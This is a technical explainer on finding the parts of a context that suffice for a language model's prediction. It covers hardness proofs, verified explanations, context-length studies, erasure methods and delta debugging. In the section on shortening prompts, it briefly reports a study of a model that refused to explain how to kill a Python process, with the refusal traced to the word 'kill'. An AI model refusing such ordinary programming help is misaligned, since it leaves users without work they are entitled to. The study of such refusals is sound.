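In a perceptron, each feature contributes to the score independently of the others, so the smallest sufficient subset consists of the features that contribute most to the decision. In a decision tree, features interact enough to make the smallest subset hard to find, even though people can read the tree's rules. For multilayer networks, even checking whether a given subset is sufficient is coNP-complete. One set of replacement words that changes the prediction is enough to show that a subset is insufficient, but a proof of sufficiency has to cover every possible set of replacements.

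Even finding a subset close to the smallest size is hard in the worst case. For the baseline and probabilistic forms, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that getting within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest size is NP-hard, where n is the number of features and ε is any positive number. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee much better than returning the full input, which is at most n times as large as any nonempty subset. For the robust form, getting within a factor of n^(½−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

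Greedy rationalization is an efficient method in this sense, so the limit applies to it. In the earlier example, A and B are informative only together. If we replace the weak hint C with 98 hints that each raise the target's probability slightly but even together never bring it above one half, the search adds all 98 before A and B and returns 100 words when two suffice. A final pass of deletions would fix this case, but no efficient fix can guarantee a nearly smallest subset in every case unless P = NP.

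The method of Ignatiev and his coauthors finds an irreducible subset with only one solver call per feature, but for neural networks each call is a coNP-complete problem. The single pass also works only if fixing more features never breaks the guarantee, which doesn't hold for the probabilistic form. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite a 2022 proof that finding an irreducible probabilistic subset is NP-hard even for decision trees. In their 2026 paper, they show that it is also NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles when the replacement values come from a finite dataset. For the smallest subset, they prove that no efficient method can stay within any bounded factor of the optimum unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains a single example.

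The same paper also has a positive result for global explanations. A global explanation is one set of features that preserves predictions on average over all inputs. Fixing more features never lowers this average, and if the data are finite, an efficient method finds an irreducible set for any model that runs efficiently. For text, however, such a set would be a list of positions, perhaps the last token and the one four places before it. The list would be the same for every context, so it would not explain why the model predicted "bark".

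For single predictions, Izza, Huang and colleagues settle for one-minimal subsets. They find these subsets efficiently for decision trees, and for naive Bayes classifiers if the numbers in the model are not too large.

All these hardness results concern the worst case. NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't imply that a problem needs exponential time. That idea comes from a separate conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to tell whether a logical formula can be true. The conjecture is wrong, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the AI-generated refutation that OpenAI released in October 2026, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. P versus NP remains open.

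The new algorithm doesn't make explanations faster to compute. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### What researchers have proved about text

In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) computed explanations of text classifiers that are provably both robust and the smallest possible. They had to limit which replacement words the guarantee covers, because if any replacement is allowed, the only valid explanation is usually the entire text.

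Their networks represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. A word outside the explanation may vary only within a box in this space, the smallest one that contains the embeddings of its k nearest neighbors. The task is then to find the smallest set of words E such that

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that keeps the words in E and moves each other word only within its box

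where M is the classifier and x the embedded text. A box also contains points that match no actual word, so the proof covers more than real substitutions.

Even a small region can be too large for the explanation to leave out any words. In one test, La Malfa and colleagues let each embedding move by up to 0.1 in any direction, and the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was all ten words.

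Where the method works, it can establish things that sampling cannot. It can search for an explanation that avoids certain words, such as people's names. For some film reviews no such explanation existed, which proves that changing only the names, within their boxes, could flip the decision.

The team also checked Anchors' selections. For one network that classified sentences from film reviews, the selected words preserved the prediction in an average of 99.6% of random variations, but only 12.5% of the selections were robust within boxes of 15 neighbors. For a convolutional network, the average was 99.5%, and none of the selections were robust within boxes of 25 neighbors. Anchors doesn't promise robustness, but the gap shows how often random testing misses rare exceptions. La Malfa and colleagues' method can also repair a selection that isn't robust by adding the fewest words needed to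 make it robust.

These proofs take a lot of computing time. The networks had at most 20,000 parameters and two output classes, and the texts had at most 100 words. Running times were erratic. One of the two search algorithms took 0.44 seconds on a tweet that took the other 25 minutes, but on another tweet it took 15 minutes and the other took less than three. Running times also rose steeply with the size of the region. When the permitted movement of each embedding grew from 0.01 to 0.1, the faster algorithm's typical time rose from about 8 seconds to about 2,500.

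Researchers have since looked for architectures that are easier to explain. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) deals with networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. Like a perceptron, such a model has no interactions between features, whereas the words in a language model's context interact in every layer.

### Training a model to output its own subset

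Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training a classifier to produce a subset along with each prediction. They call this sufficient subset training. The network has two outputs, the predicted class and a score between 0 and 1 for every token. Tokens whose score reaches a threshold form the subset. The network then runs a second time with the other tokens replaced, and training reduces the sum of three losses:

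total loss = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

L_pred is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong label from the full text. L_faith is the penalty when the second run departs from the class predicted in the first. L_card is the sum of the scores, and minimizing it keeps the subset small. The weights λ and ξ balance the three terms.

The second run replaces every unselected token with a mask token for the baseline form and with a random token for the probabilistic form. The researchers adapted BERT, a 2018 language model, for classification and trained it on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. They compared the results with those from Carter and colleagues' deletion method, applied to normally trained versions of the same model. Each cell below gives the share of tokens in the subset, followed by how often the subset preserved the prediction.

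| Texts | Other tokens become | Deletion method | Subset training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | mask tokens | 22.6%, 97.9% | 29.0%, 98.1% |
| Film reviews | random tokens | 22.6%, 89.0% | 49.7%, 95.7% |
| Sentence pairs | mask tokens | 12.7%, 49.3% | 39.0%, 95.9% |
| Sentence pairs | random tokens | 12.7%, 44.8% | 53.7%, 95.4% |

The clearest gain is speed. The trained models produce a subset in about a millisecond, while the deletion method takes 15 to 23 seconds. Training them takes roughly twice the computation and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. The gain in sufficiency is harder to judge because the subsets are also longer, which makes them more likely to be sufficient. On film reviews with mask tokens, the deletion method does about as well with fewer words.

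The subsets for random replacement are somewhat suspect because they contain about half of the tokens. In an experiment on digit images, the researchers found that when L_card has almost no weight, the selection stays near the arbitrary half of the input that the untrained network starts with. They attribute the longer text subsets to the difficulty of withstanding random words, and the subset in their example does include phrases such as "wandering off the tv". We can't tell from the sizes alone which explanation is right. The percentages were measured on test texts, without a proof for any single prediction, and the researchers did not train text models for the robust form.

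### From a few classes to a whole vocabulary

Neither approach yet extends to next-token prediction. With two classes, a proof of robustness has to show only that one score stays above the other. To prove that "bark" stays in first place in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a verifier would have to show that its score stays above the other 49,999 for every permitted replacement. If "bark" and "howl" were nearly tied, the explanation would have to include nearly every word.

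The choice of neighborhoods is also harder. La Malfa and colleagues trained their embeddings on sentiment, so a word's neighbors tend to push the classifier toward the same label. No comparable measure of similarity works for every next token. "France" and "Spain" are close in most embeddings, but they lead to different words after "The capital of France is". The verification tools would also have to handle attention layers and far larger networks. The smaller of the code models that Khati and colleagues explained has 110 million parameters, 5,500 times as many as the largest network in these proofs.

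Sufficient subset training doesn't need a verifier, but like Lei and colleagues' method, it assumes one prediction per text. During training, a language model computes all the predictions in a 1,000-token text in one run. Each prediction would need its own second run with different tokens replaced, so one extra run per text would become about 1,000.

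## The case for the shortest recent stretch of context

The search is much easier if a rationale has to be an unbroken stretch of the most recent tokens, because only its length is unknown. A context of t tokens has t such stretches, from the last token alone to the whole text, whereas 2^(t−1) subsets include the last token. For 100 tokens, that means 100 candidates instead of about 6 × 10²⁹. A program can test the stretches from shortest to longest and stop at the first one from which the model still predicts the target. This finds the shortest sufficient stretch exactly, without a solver or approximation.

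The model also receives ordinary text. The last 50 tokens of a news article are still grammatical, except that the first sentence may be missing its beginning. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, point out that most large models were trained on text like this. Developers usually join the training documents end to end and cut the result into chunks of a fixed length, so many chunks begin partway through a document. The search therefore doesn't need the fine-tuning that Vafa and colleagues' method requires.

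Requiring an unbroken recent stretch makes the explanation much longer when a prediction depends on distant text. In one test, Vakilian and colleagues insert the sentence "The magic number is", followed by six random digits, into a long document and end the document with a prompt for that number. If the sentence is 5,000 tokens from the end, the shortest sufficient stretch has more than 5,000 tokens. A subset containing only the inserted sentence and the prompt, perhaps 30 tokens in all, might be enough.

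Every sufficient stretch is also a sufficient subset, so the smallest subset can't have more tokens than the shortest stretch, provided that both searches use the same test and hide tokens in the same way. The smallest subset can still include tokens outside that stretch. For example, a prediction might follow from the last 60 tokens, and also from the last token together with a name 3,000 tokens earlier. The smallest subset would then be those two tokens.

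### Context length probing

Cífka and Liutkus don't stop at the first stretch that works. Their method, context length probing, runs the model on every stretch from 1 to 1,023 tokens and tracks how the next-token distribution changes. Let p be the distribution from the longest stretch and q_c the one from the last c tokens. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much information the shorter stretch loses:

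D(c) = Σ p log(p / q_c)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and D(c) is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Each context token then gets a differential importance score. For the token c places from the end, it is

score(c) = D(c − 1) − D(c)

A token's score is how much closer the prediction comes to the reference when that token joins the stretch. The score is negative if the token moves the prediction further away. The intermediate terms cancel, so the scores add up to D(1), the loss from keeping only the last token.

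One of their examples is a passage from a Harry Potter novel. A barn owl swoops through the dining room window, Mrs Mason runs screaming from the house, and her husband explains that she is mortally afraid of "birds". When the model is given only the text from the end of Mrs Mason's escape onward, its top continuations are "the", "them", "him", "Harry" and "spiders". The divergence drops sharply when the stretch extends back to "swoop" and "owl".

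A high score means that a token adds something to the text after it, not that the token is important on its own. The toy models from the first section show how much the score depends on word order. Suppose the context is A, B, C, with C the most recent. Each model again gives the target a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 and gives the rest to one rival word.

| Word joining the stretch | Score in the either-word model | Score in the both-words model |
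|---|---|---|
| B, joining C | 1.76 | 0 |
| A, joining B and C | 0 | 1.76 |

A and B have the same role in both models, but one of them always gets all the credit. This is the more recent word in the either-word model, because it makes the other redundant, and the more distant word in the both-words model, because it completes the pair.

A single run on a segment gives a prediction at every position, each with a different amount of text before it. Sliding a window one token at a time over a document of N tokens therefore takes only N runs to cover every context length for every target. Moving the window k tokens at a time divides the number of runs by k, but the scores then apply to blocks of k tokens.

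Cífka and Liutkus applied this to eight documents with about 20,700 tokens in total, using two versions of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, all old models now. Most of the improvement in prediction came from stretches of 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, GPT-J's average loss leveled off at around 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the exception. They were the hardest words to predict from a short stretch, but GPT-J predicted them better than common nouns once it had 162 tokens, and it kept improving with more.

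### Minimal context length

Vakilian and colleagues ask a yes-or-no question of each stretch. They define the minimal context length of a prediction as the length of the shortest recent stretch from which the model ranks the actual next token first, with a lead of at least 0.2 over the runner-up:

MCL = min { ℓ : top-ranked token given the last ℓ tokens = target, and p₁ − p₂ ≥ 0.2 }

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities. The team ran Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2 7B on six datasets. Three contain shorter documents (Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages), and the team used the first 1,000 tokens of each document. The other three have contexts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, from US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters. The team took about 10,000 contexts from each dataset, 100 from each of 100 documents. They kept only the cases in which the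 model predicted the next token correctly and confidently from the full context.

They then tried stretches of 32, 48, 64 tokens and so on in the shorter documents, and 32, 96, 160 and so on in the longer ones. Even a context of 7,000 tokens takes at most about 110 runs. They hid the earlier text with an attention mask, so the remaining tokens kept their original positions.

Between 75% and 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. For Llama 3, 75% of predictions on government reports needed no more than 96 tokens, and about 80% of those on news articles and Wikipedia needed no more than 64. Elsewhere the paper gives a range of 80–90% across models and datasets. The number of predictions falls roughly as a power of the required length, with an exponent of 2 to 2.5 for the shorter documents and 1.5 to 2 for the longer ones. With an exponent of 2, a requirement twice as long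 is a quarter as common.

The researchers found that the pattern held for eight languages, computer code, mathematical and medical texts, Llama models of different sizes and the newer Qwen3 8B. It was slightly stronger in chains of thought written by a reasoning model. *How Much Context Does Natural Language Actually Require?* measured context in relative terms and similarly found that, under greedy decoding, over 80% of tokens need less than the most recent 10% of the context for an identical prediction.

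### Matching the whole distribution

Vakilian and colleagues also define a distribution-aware version of minimal context length, which applies their Jensen–Shannon tolerance to the whole next-token distribution. It doesn't require knowing the actual next token, so it works while a model is generating text. Far fewer predictions pass with a short stretch. For Llama 3, the shares are:

| Texts | Length of stretch | Target first with a lead of 0.2 | Similar distribution |
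|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | up to 96 tokens | 75.2% | 36.4% |
| News articles | up to 64 tokens | 80.5% | 45.4% |
| Wikipedia | up to 64 tokens | 78.2% | 31.7% |

The histogram of required lengths is much flatter with a tolerance of 0.1 than with 0.2. If a word has a probability of 0.90 given the full context, and the other words keep their relative proportions, its probability may fall to about 0.67 under a tolerance of 0.2, but only to about 0.80 under 0.1. When a prediction needs only a short stretch at 0.2 but a longer one at 0.1, the short stretch came close to reproducing the full-context prediction, with a remaining difference between 0.1 and 0.2.

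Distant text seems to change almost all predictions slightly. In *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that three long-context models gave to the words of six books as the available context doubled. Increasing the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens raised the probability of the actual next token in 53–55% of cases and lowered it in 44–45%. The average prediction error fell by only 1–2%. Even an increase from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens changed the probability for at least three quarters of the tokens. A criterion that requires only the same top-ranked word ignores nearly all of these changes, while a tight tolerance on the whole distribution detects more of them.

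The histograms for the distribution-aware version are also coarser. Their bars show length in tenths of the context, so the shortest stretch on the chart for a 6,500-token document is 650 tokens.

### Does most of the context go unused?

The 75–80% figure covers only predictions that the model gets right with enough confidence to pass the filter, which is one reason it does not show that language models make little use of anything beyond the last paragraph. Distant information may well matter most for the predictions that the filter excludes. If half of all predictions passed the filter, a share of 78% among them would be 39% of all predictions.

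Another experiment by Vakilian and colleagues gives a rough idea of what happens without that filter. They built a detector for predictions that depend on distant text. It measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's next-token distribution given only the last 32 tokens and its distribution given the full context. They tested it on 5,000 contexts from government reports, labeling a context "long" if the text before the last 32 tokens raised the actual next token's probability more than sevenfold, to at least 0.37. The detector's published error rates imply that only about 5% of the contexts met this condition, so strong dependence on distant text looks rare in such documents, at least in contexts of up to 1,000 tokens. But the condition excludes a rise from 0.2 to 0.6, which could easily change which token ranks first.

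Rare cases can still matter a lot. When the detector flags a context, the researchers' decoding method boosts the words that the full context makes more probable. On questions about long stories, this raised Llama 3 8B's score from 24 to 32 out of 100. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* argues more generally that an average over all tokens hides the key tokens that depend on long context. The later *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) adopts this view and scores long-context ability only on tokens that a reference model predicts clearly better from the full context than from a nearby chunk.

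Researchers disagree about which tokens benefit most from longer context. In 2021, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* identified infrequent tokens, tokens inside split words, and tokens that a model could copy only from far back in the text. Hu and colleagues found the largest gains for nouns and adjectives, and larger gains for the first token of a word than for later ones. In Vakilian and colleagues' data, a token's place in its word made no meaningful difference, and adjectives and adverbs needed slightly longer stretches than nouns and verbs. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' different measures, since a noun's probability can rise a lot without changing its rank.

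The shortest length tested, however, was 32 tokens, so the method overstates how much text some predictions need. A prediction that needs only three tokens still gets a minimal context length of 32. In the longer documents, the next length tested was 96, so a result of 96 could mean that the prediction needed anywhere from 33 to 96 tokens. Ninety-six tokens are also about 70 English words, which is long for an explanation of one word. In the shorter documents, about a tenth of the contexts had no more than 100 tokens, so a stretch of 64 was most of the text the model had.

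### When a longer stretch reverses the prediction

The search stops at the first length that succeeds and doesn't test longer ones. Suppose the last 32 tokens describe dogs at a gate, and the model predicts "bark". The last 200 tokens add that these dogs belong to a breed that howls, and the prediction changes to "howl". The full context adds that their owner has trained them out of howling, and the prediction returns to "bark". The minimal context length is 32, and the filter keeps the case because the full context gives the right word, even though both distant sentences affected the model's prediction. Context length probing tests every length, so it would show these effects as a negative score followed by a positive one.

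Reversals also make binary search unreliable. If a sufficient stretch always stayed sufficient when extended, a program could find the shortest one in a 7,000-token context in about 13 runs by halving the range of possible lengths at each step. With reversals, this search can return a stretch that is longer than necessary.

Vakilian and colleagues don't report how often predictions reverse in this way. Experiments on complete answers suggest that reversals happen even when the added text is meaningless. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random pseudo-words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. But on the tenth of questions where accuracy dropped most, GPT-5.5's fell by up to 12 points and Mistral Large 3's by up to 53. The averages barely moved because accuracy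 rose on other questions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that a long input can lower performance even when all the relevant evidence comes immediately before the question.

### Gains from text thousands of characters away

Distant text also helps on average. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters predicted what came next in a text as they were given more of it. On web pages, the average error was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, which is more than 2,000 tokens. Wikipedia articles showed a similar decline, while poems seemed to level off. As the context grew, a larger share of tokens became almost certain, which accounted for part of the gain.

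This is compatible with the 75–80% figure. A word can rank first given only 96 tokens and still become more probable given 2,000, and the minority of predictions that need a long stretch can account for much of the average gain. The shortest sufficient stretch is the minimum text needed to produce the word, and text outside it can still affect the word's probability.

*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses "short" in yet another sense. It reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks if the surrounding software frequently compacts the history. The resulting short contexts typically run to 16,000–50,000 tokens, at least 160 times the 96 tokens in Vakilian and colleagues' result. Compaction can also carry an early fact forward into the recent text, so a model may still depend on something it first read 200,000 tokens ago.

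## The case for erasure

To test part of an input by erasure, a researcher removes or replaces it, runs the model again and checks whether the prediction changes. Cutting a context down to its most recent words is a special case that removes words only from the beginning. On this view, a word matters if the model would have predicted something else, or the same thing less confidently, without it.

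Erasure starts from the prediction being explained and the full context that produced it, and leaves most of the text in place. A 500-token context with one token missing is much closer to ordinary text than four tokens picked out of it, so a change in the prediction is less likely to result from the input being unusual. The main weakness of erasure is that it can miss repeated evidence, as in the either-word model, where no single removal changes the prediction.

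### Leaving out one word at a time

The simplest version is called leave-one-out. The model runs once on the full context and once without each word, and the word's score is the fall in the target's log-probability:

effect(i) = log p(target | context) − log p(target | context without word i)

A context of t tokens takes t runs in addition to the first, all on nearly the full text.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a relative version of this score to three sentiment classifiers, all recurrent networks from before the transformer era. For a word w in a film-review sentence, it is

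importance(w) = log p(label | text without w) / log p(label | text) − 1

The score is 0 if removing the word changes nothing and positive if the word helped. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign and could never exceed 1, but the reported scores reach 104, so they must follow this version.) In the most accurate of the three networks, "masterpiece" averaged 104 and "dreadful" 44.

Such large numbers partly reflect the division. Suppose that removing a word lowers the label's probability to 0.1. The importance is 20.9 if the probability started at 0.9, but only 2.3 if it started at 0.5. Without the division, the differences in log-probability are 2.2 and 1.6, which are much easier to compare across predictions.

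Some scores were negative, which means that the network did better without the word. The lowest was −0.90, for "revelatory" in a sentence labeled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Removing a word with that score would, for example, raise a label's probability from 0.1 to 0.79. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a sentence that advised readers to skip work to see the film. Li and colleagues used these cases to find out why the classifier made mistakes, so they scored the correct label. To explain a prediction, one would instead score the label or token that the model ranked first, whether or not it was correct.

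### The fewest words whose removal flips the decision

To measure the effect of whole phrases, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the classifier's label:

minimize |D| subject to label(text without D) ≠ label(text)

Any set that meets this condition is a flipping set. Finding the smallest flipping set is like finding a rationale, except that it minimizes the number of words removed instead of the number kept. Both searches have the same number of possible sets to try.

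Li and colleagues trained a second network to choose which words to delete from a review. If the deletions change the label, the reward is 1 divided by the number of deleted words. Otherwise the reward is zero. A penalty for switching between kept and deleted words within a sentence favors whole phrases, so the search doesn't exactly minimize the number of deleted words. It also doesn't guarantee the smallest set for any single review.

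Li and colleagues tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews that came with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for rooms, service, value and location. The deletions for each rating were mostly phrases about that part of the stay. One of the two classifiers required more deletions than the other, sometimes including passages on a different topic, and they concluded that it was harder to interpret. It was also less accurate, predicting 30% to 51% of ratings correctly, compared with 38% to 54% for the other. However, the evidence is four sample reviews, and even a change from 4 to 5 counts as a flip.

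That last problem is worse for a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Deleting a word may change the prediction from "bark" to "barked", which meets the condition but explains little. It is better to ask about a specific alternative, such as why the model predicted "bark" and not "howl". Then only deletions that make "howl" the top prediction would count.

Carter and colleagues raise a different objection, that searching for a small set of words whose removal changes the decision can turn up adversarial artifacts, which are odd deletions that happen to disrupt the model and are hard to interpret. The deleted words also need not support the decision by themselves, since their effect depends on all the words that remain.

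### How flipping sets determine sufficient subsets

Flipping sets and sufficient subsets are more closely related than this suggests. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that each kind of set determines the other in classifiers that they can express in logic. The proof builds on work by Reiter in the 1980s. One of their examples is a decision tree that predicts whether a person will read or skip a book. Its rule amounts to

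read = short AND (new thread OR known author)

Take a short item that starts a new thread, has a known author and reaches the reader at work. The tree predicts "read", and the place makes no difference. Two irreducible sets of facts are sufficient for this prediction: {short, new} and {short, known}. There are also two irreducible flipping sets. Changing "short" to "long" is enough to flip the prediction, and so is changing both "new" and "known" to their opposites. Every sufficient set has a fact in common with every flipping set:

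| Sufficient set | In common with {short} | In common with {new, known} |
|---|---|---|
| {short, new} | short | new |
| {short, known} | short | known |

This holds in general if we assume that adding words to a sufficient subset never makes it insufficient. A set D of words is flipping if the words left after removing it are not sufficient.

1. Every sufficient subset S shares a word with every flipping set D. If they had no word in common, all of S would remain after the removal of D. The remaining words would then contain a sufficient subset, and by the assumption they would be sufficient too. D would not be a flipping set.
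2. Any set S that shares a word with every irreducible flipping set is sufficient. If S were not sufficient, removing all the words outside S would flip the prediction, so those words would form a flipping set. That set contains an irreducible flipping set, which has no word in common with S.

The sufficient subsets are therefore exactly the sets that share a word with every irreducible flipping set. A sufficient subset is irreducible if removing any of its words would leave it with no word in common with at least one of those flipping sets. By the same argument, the flipping sets are exactly the sets that share a word with every irreducible sufficient subset. In the example, the irreducible flipping sets are {short} and {new, known}, so a sufficient subset must contain "short" and at least one of "new" and "known". The irreducible sufficient subsets are therefore {short, new} and {short,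 known}.

The relation can also be used to find a missing explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues give {short, new} as the only irreducible explanation for this item, but they missed {short, known}. If {short, new} were the only one, "new" would be a flipping set on its own. It isn't, because the tree still predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author.

Flipping sets can prove that a rationale is as small as possible, which greedy rationalization cannot do. If no two of k flipping sets share a word, a sufficient subset needs a different word from each and so has at least k words. The flipping sets {short} and {new, known} share no facts, so every explanation of the book prediction has at least two facts. Likewise, if removing any one of five words flips a prediction, every sufficient subset contains all five. The solver search for smallest explanations, described earlier, uses the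 same relation when it adds one requirement for each way it finds to change the prediction.

Listing all the sets can still take far too long. If ten separate pairs of words are each sufficient, there are 1,024 irreducible flipping sets, one for each way of picking one word from each pair.

### Where the relation fails for partial texts

Ignatiev and colleagues use the strict guarantee. Fixing more features can't break it, so the assumption always holds. But almost any word in a language model's context has some replacement that changes the prediction, so almost every word would be a flipping set by itself. A sufficient subset would then have to include nearly all of them.

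Vafa and colleagues use the weaker test of running the model on the rationale alone, and under this test the assumption can fail. The earlier example has A and two negations, B and C, that cancel each other. Removing B from the full context flips the prediction, so {B} is a flipping set, yet it shares no words with the sufficient set {A}.

The bound on size also fails. {A}, {B} and {C} are three disjoint flipping sets, so the bound would imply that a rationale needs three words, but one is enough. The second step of the proof still holds because it doesn't use the assumption. A set that shares a word with every flipping set is still sufficient, but it may be much longer than necessary, and in this example it is the entire context.

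The negative scores that Li and colleagues found show that extra words can weaken a correct prediction even when they aren't negations. Carter and colleagues saw the same pattern when they deleted words from beer reviews one at a time. The first words they deleted were generally evidence against the classifier's decision.

The searches for the two kinds of set also have to use the same test. If a researcher finds flipping sets by deleting words and rationales by masking them, the model receives different inputs in the two searches, so the researcher has no reason to expect the sets to overlap. The same problem arises if one search tests for top rank and the other for a probability above some threshold.

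### Sufficient input subsets

Erasure can also produce a sufficient subset directly, if the search keeps deleting words until only the essential ones remain. The backward selection of Carter and colleagues masks the word whose loss lowers the score least at each step until none is left, then restores words in reverse order until the score reaches a threshold. They call the results sufficient input subsets. Vafa and colleagues object that removal methods are inefficient and don't aim for sufficient explanations. The second objection applies to flipping sets but not to backward selection.

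For the beer reviews, the model outputs an aroma score between 0 and 1. Carter and colleagues treat 0.85 or more as strongly positive and 0.45 or less as strongly negative, and they don't explain reviews in between. A subset only has to reach the threshold, not the original score. If a review scores 0.97, a subset that scores 0.86 is enough, even if it leaves out words that made the model more certain. Raising the threshold would bring some of those words back.

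Carter and colleagues prove that repeating the search after masking each subset works as intended in some simple cases. If the model's score is the highest of several scores, each computed from its own group of words, the search returns every group that reaches the threshold by itself, but only with all its words. If the model's score is the lowest of the group scores, the search returns a single subset that combines all the groups.

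Masking the whole collection at once always changes the decision, so its words form a flipping set, though usually not a small one. The collection also shows how robust the decision is to deletions. If a review contains three sufficient subsets that share no words, and adding words never undoes the decision, flipping it takes at least three deletions, one from each subset.

The collection can omit sufficient subsets, though, because its members cannot share words. In the book example, the search would return only one of {short, new} and {short, known}, because both need "short" and nothing sufficient is left once the search has masked it. So although most beer reviews yielded only one or two subsets, they may have contained more ways of reaching the decision.

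Backward selection rescores every remaining word after each deletion. To see what this gains, Carter and colleagues also ranked the words just once, by their leave-one-out effects, and added them in that order until the score reached the threshold. These are the median lengths of the resulting rationales, as a share of the review:

| Rating | Backward selection | Leave-one-out ranking |
|---|---|---|
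| Aroma | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Appearance | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Palate | 2.4% | 2.8% |

In a 120-word review, the difference for aroma is about one or two words. Ranking the words once takes 120 runs, while a full sweep of backward selection takes 7,260. The model can process all the candidates for one step in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence. For these classifiers, the single ranking was nearly as good as backward selection, but it would do worse on text with a lot of repeated evidence.

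### Delta debugging

Backward selection needs a run for every word it considers deleting, even in a long passage that has nothing to do with the prediction. Delta debugging, the technique from software testing mentioned earlier, tries to delete such passages all at once. Its standard algorithm, ddmin, works as follows:

1. Divide the context into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If one is sufficient, keep only that part and return to step 1.
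3. Otherwise, try removing each part in turn. If the rest is sufficient, keep the rest and return to step 2 with the parts that are left.
4. If nothing worked, divide the text into twice as many parts and return to step 2. Stop when every part is a single word.

Suppose a context has eight words, and the model predicts the target only if it receives the second and the seventh. Neither half of the context is sufficient, and neither is any quarter. But the model still predicts the target after the algorithm removes the third and fourth words, and then the fifth and sixth. The algorithm next tries removing single words and deletes the first and the eighth, which leaves the second and the seventh.

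The result of ddmin is one-minimal because the algorithm stops only when no remaining word can be removed on its own. Like other deletion searches, it can miss the smallest sufficient subset.

According to *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, ddmin needs only about log₂ n tests for n elements in the best case, when one half is always sufficient. In the worst case it needs n² + 3n. The table compares it with the other two searches for a 100-token context in which the last token always stays:

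| Search | Runs of the model | What each run must return | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization, ten-token result | 855 | the target's probability and rank | sufficient |
| Backward selection | 4,950 | the target's probability | sufficient and one-minimal |
| Delta debugging | 7 to 10,098 | whether the prediction is the same | sufficient and one-minimal |

Each run of greedy rationalization also takes less compute, because its inputs stay short. Delta debugging works best when the useful words are close together and it can remove large blocks early. It may need more runs than backward selection when the useful words are scattered across the context.

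Erasure checks only whether the target is still the top prediction after each deletion. A weak hint that raises the target's probability therefore can't cause the errors it causes in greedy rationalization. But erasure also can't distinguish a harmless deletion from one that nearly changes the prediction, so it keeps any deletion that leaves the target on top, even by a tiny margin.

*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the technique, and language can break all of them:

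- **Monotonicity** means that adding elements never undoes the outcome. Negations can violate this.
- **Unambiguity** means that only one group of elements is responsible. Repeated evidence violates it, as in the either-word model.
- **Consistency** means that every test has a definite result. A model that samples its output may pass a test once and fail it the next time.

The result is still one-minimal without the first two, since the final round checks every deletion directly, but it may contain a smaller sufficient subset. *SkillReducer* (2026) uses ddmin to shorten the descriptions that AI agents use to choose among their skills. It assumes monotonicity and so describes its result as having no smaller subset that works.

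### Shortening few-shot prompts

Delta debugging needs only a yes-or-no test, so it can also explain outputs longer than one token, and it works on models that don't reveal their probabilities. For example, when a model refused to explain how to kill a Python process, *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used delta debugging to trace the refusal to the single word "kill".

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) applied it to a few-shot prompt, one that includes worked examples, for turning requests for Python functions into logic. In the worked example, each request has a label such as P1, each of its requirements has a label such as C1, and a formula joins them. The material open to deletion was 1,749 characters long.

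The researchers ran the search on six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing tokens, and zero is meant to remove it. The researchers accepted a deletion only if, on two test inputs, the model gave the same formulas as it did with the full example, and gave them again in a repeat run.

On average, the search removed 65.3% of the characters, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The figure ranged from 38.4% for Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, both at temperature zero. The search removed the most text for the two largest models. Size was not the only factor, since the search removed 68% on average for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 but 44% for Mistral Small, a model more than twice as large. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect.

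Some of these differences may come from the search rather than the models. Delta debugging finds one of possibly many one-minimal prompts, and a single unstable result early in the search can change which one it finds. For Qwen 2.5 32B, it removed 70% of the characters at temperature 0 and 56% at 0.5.

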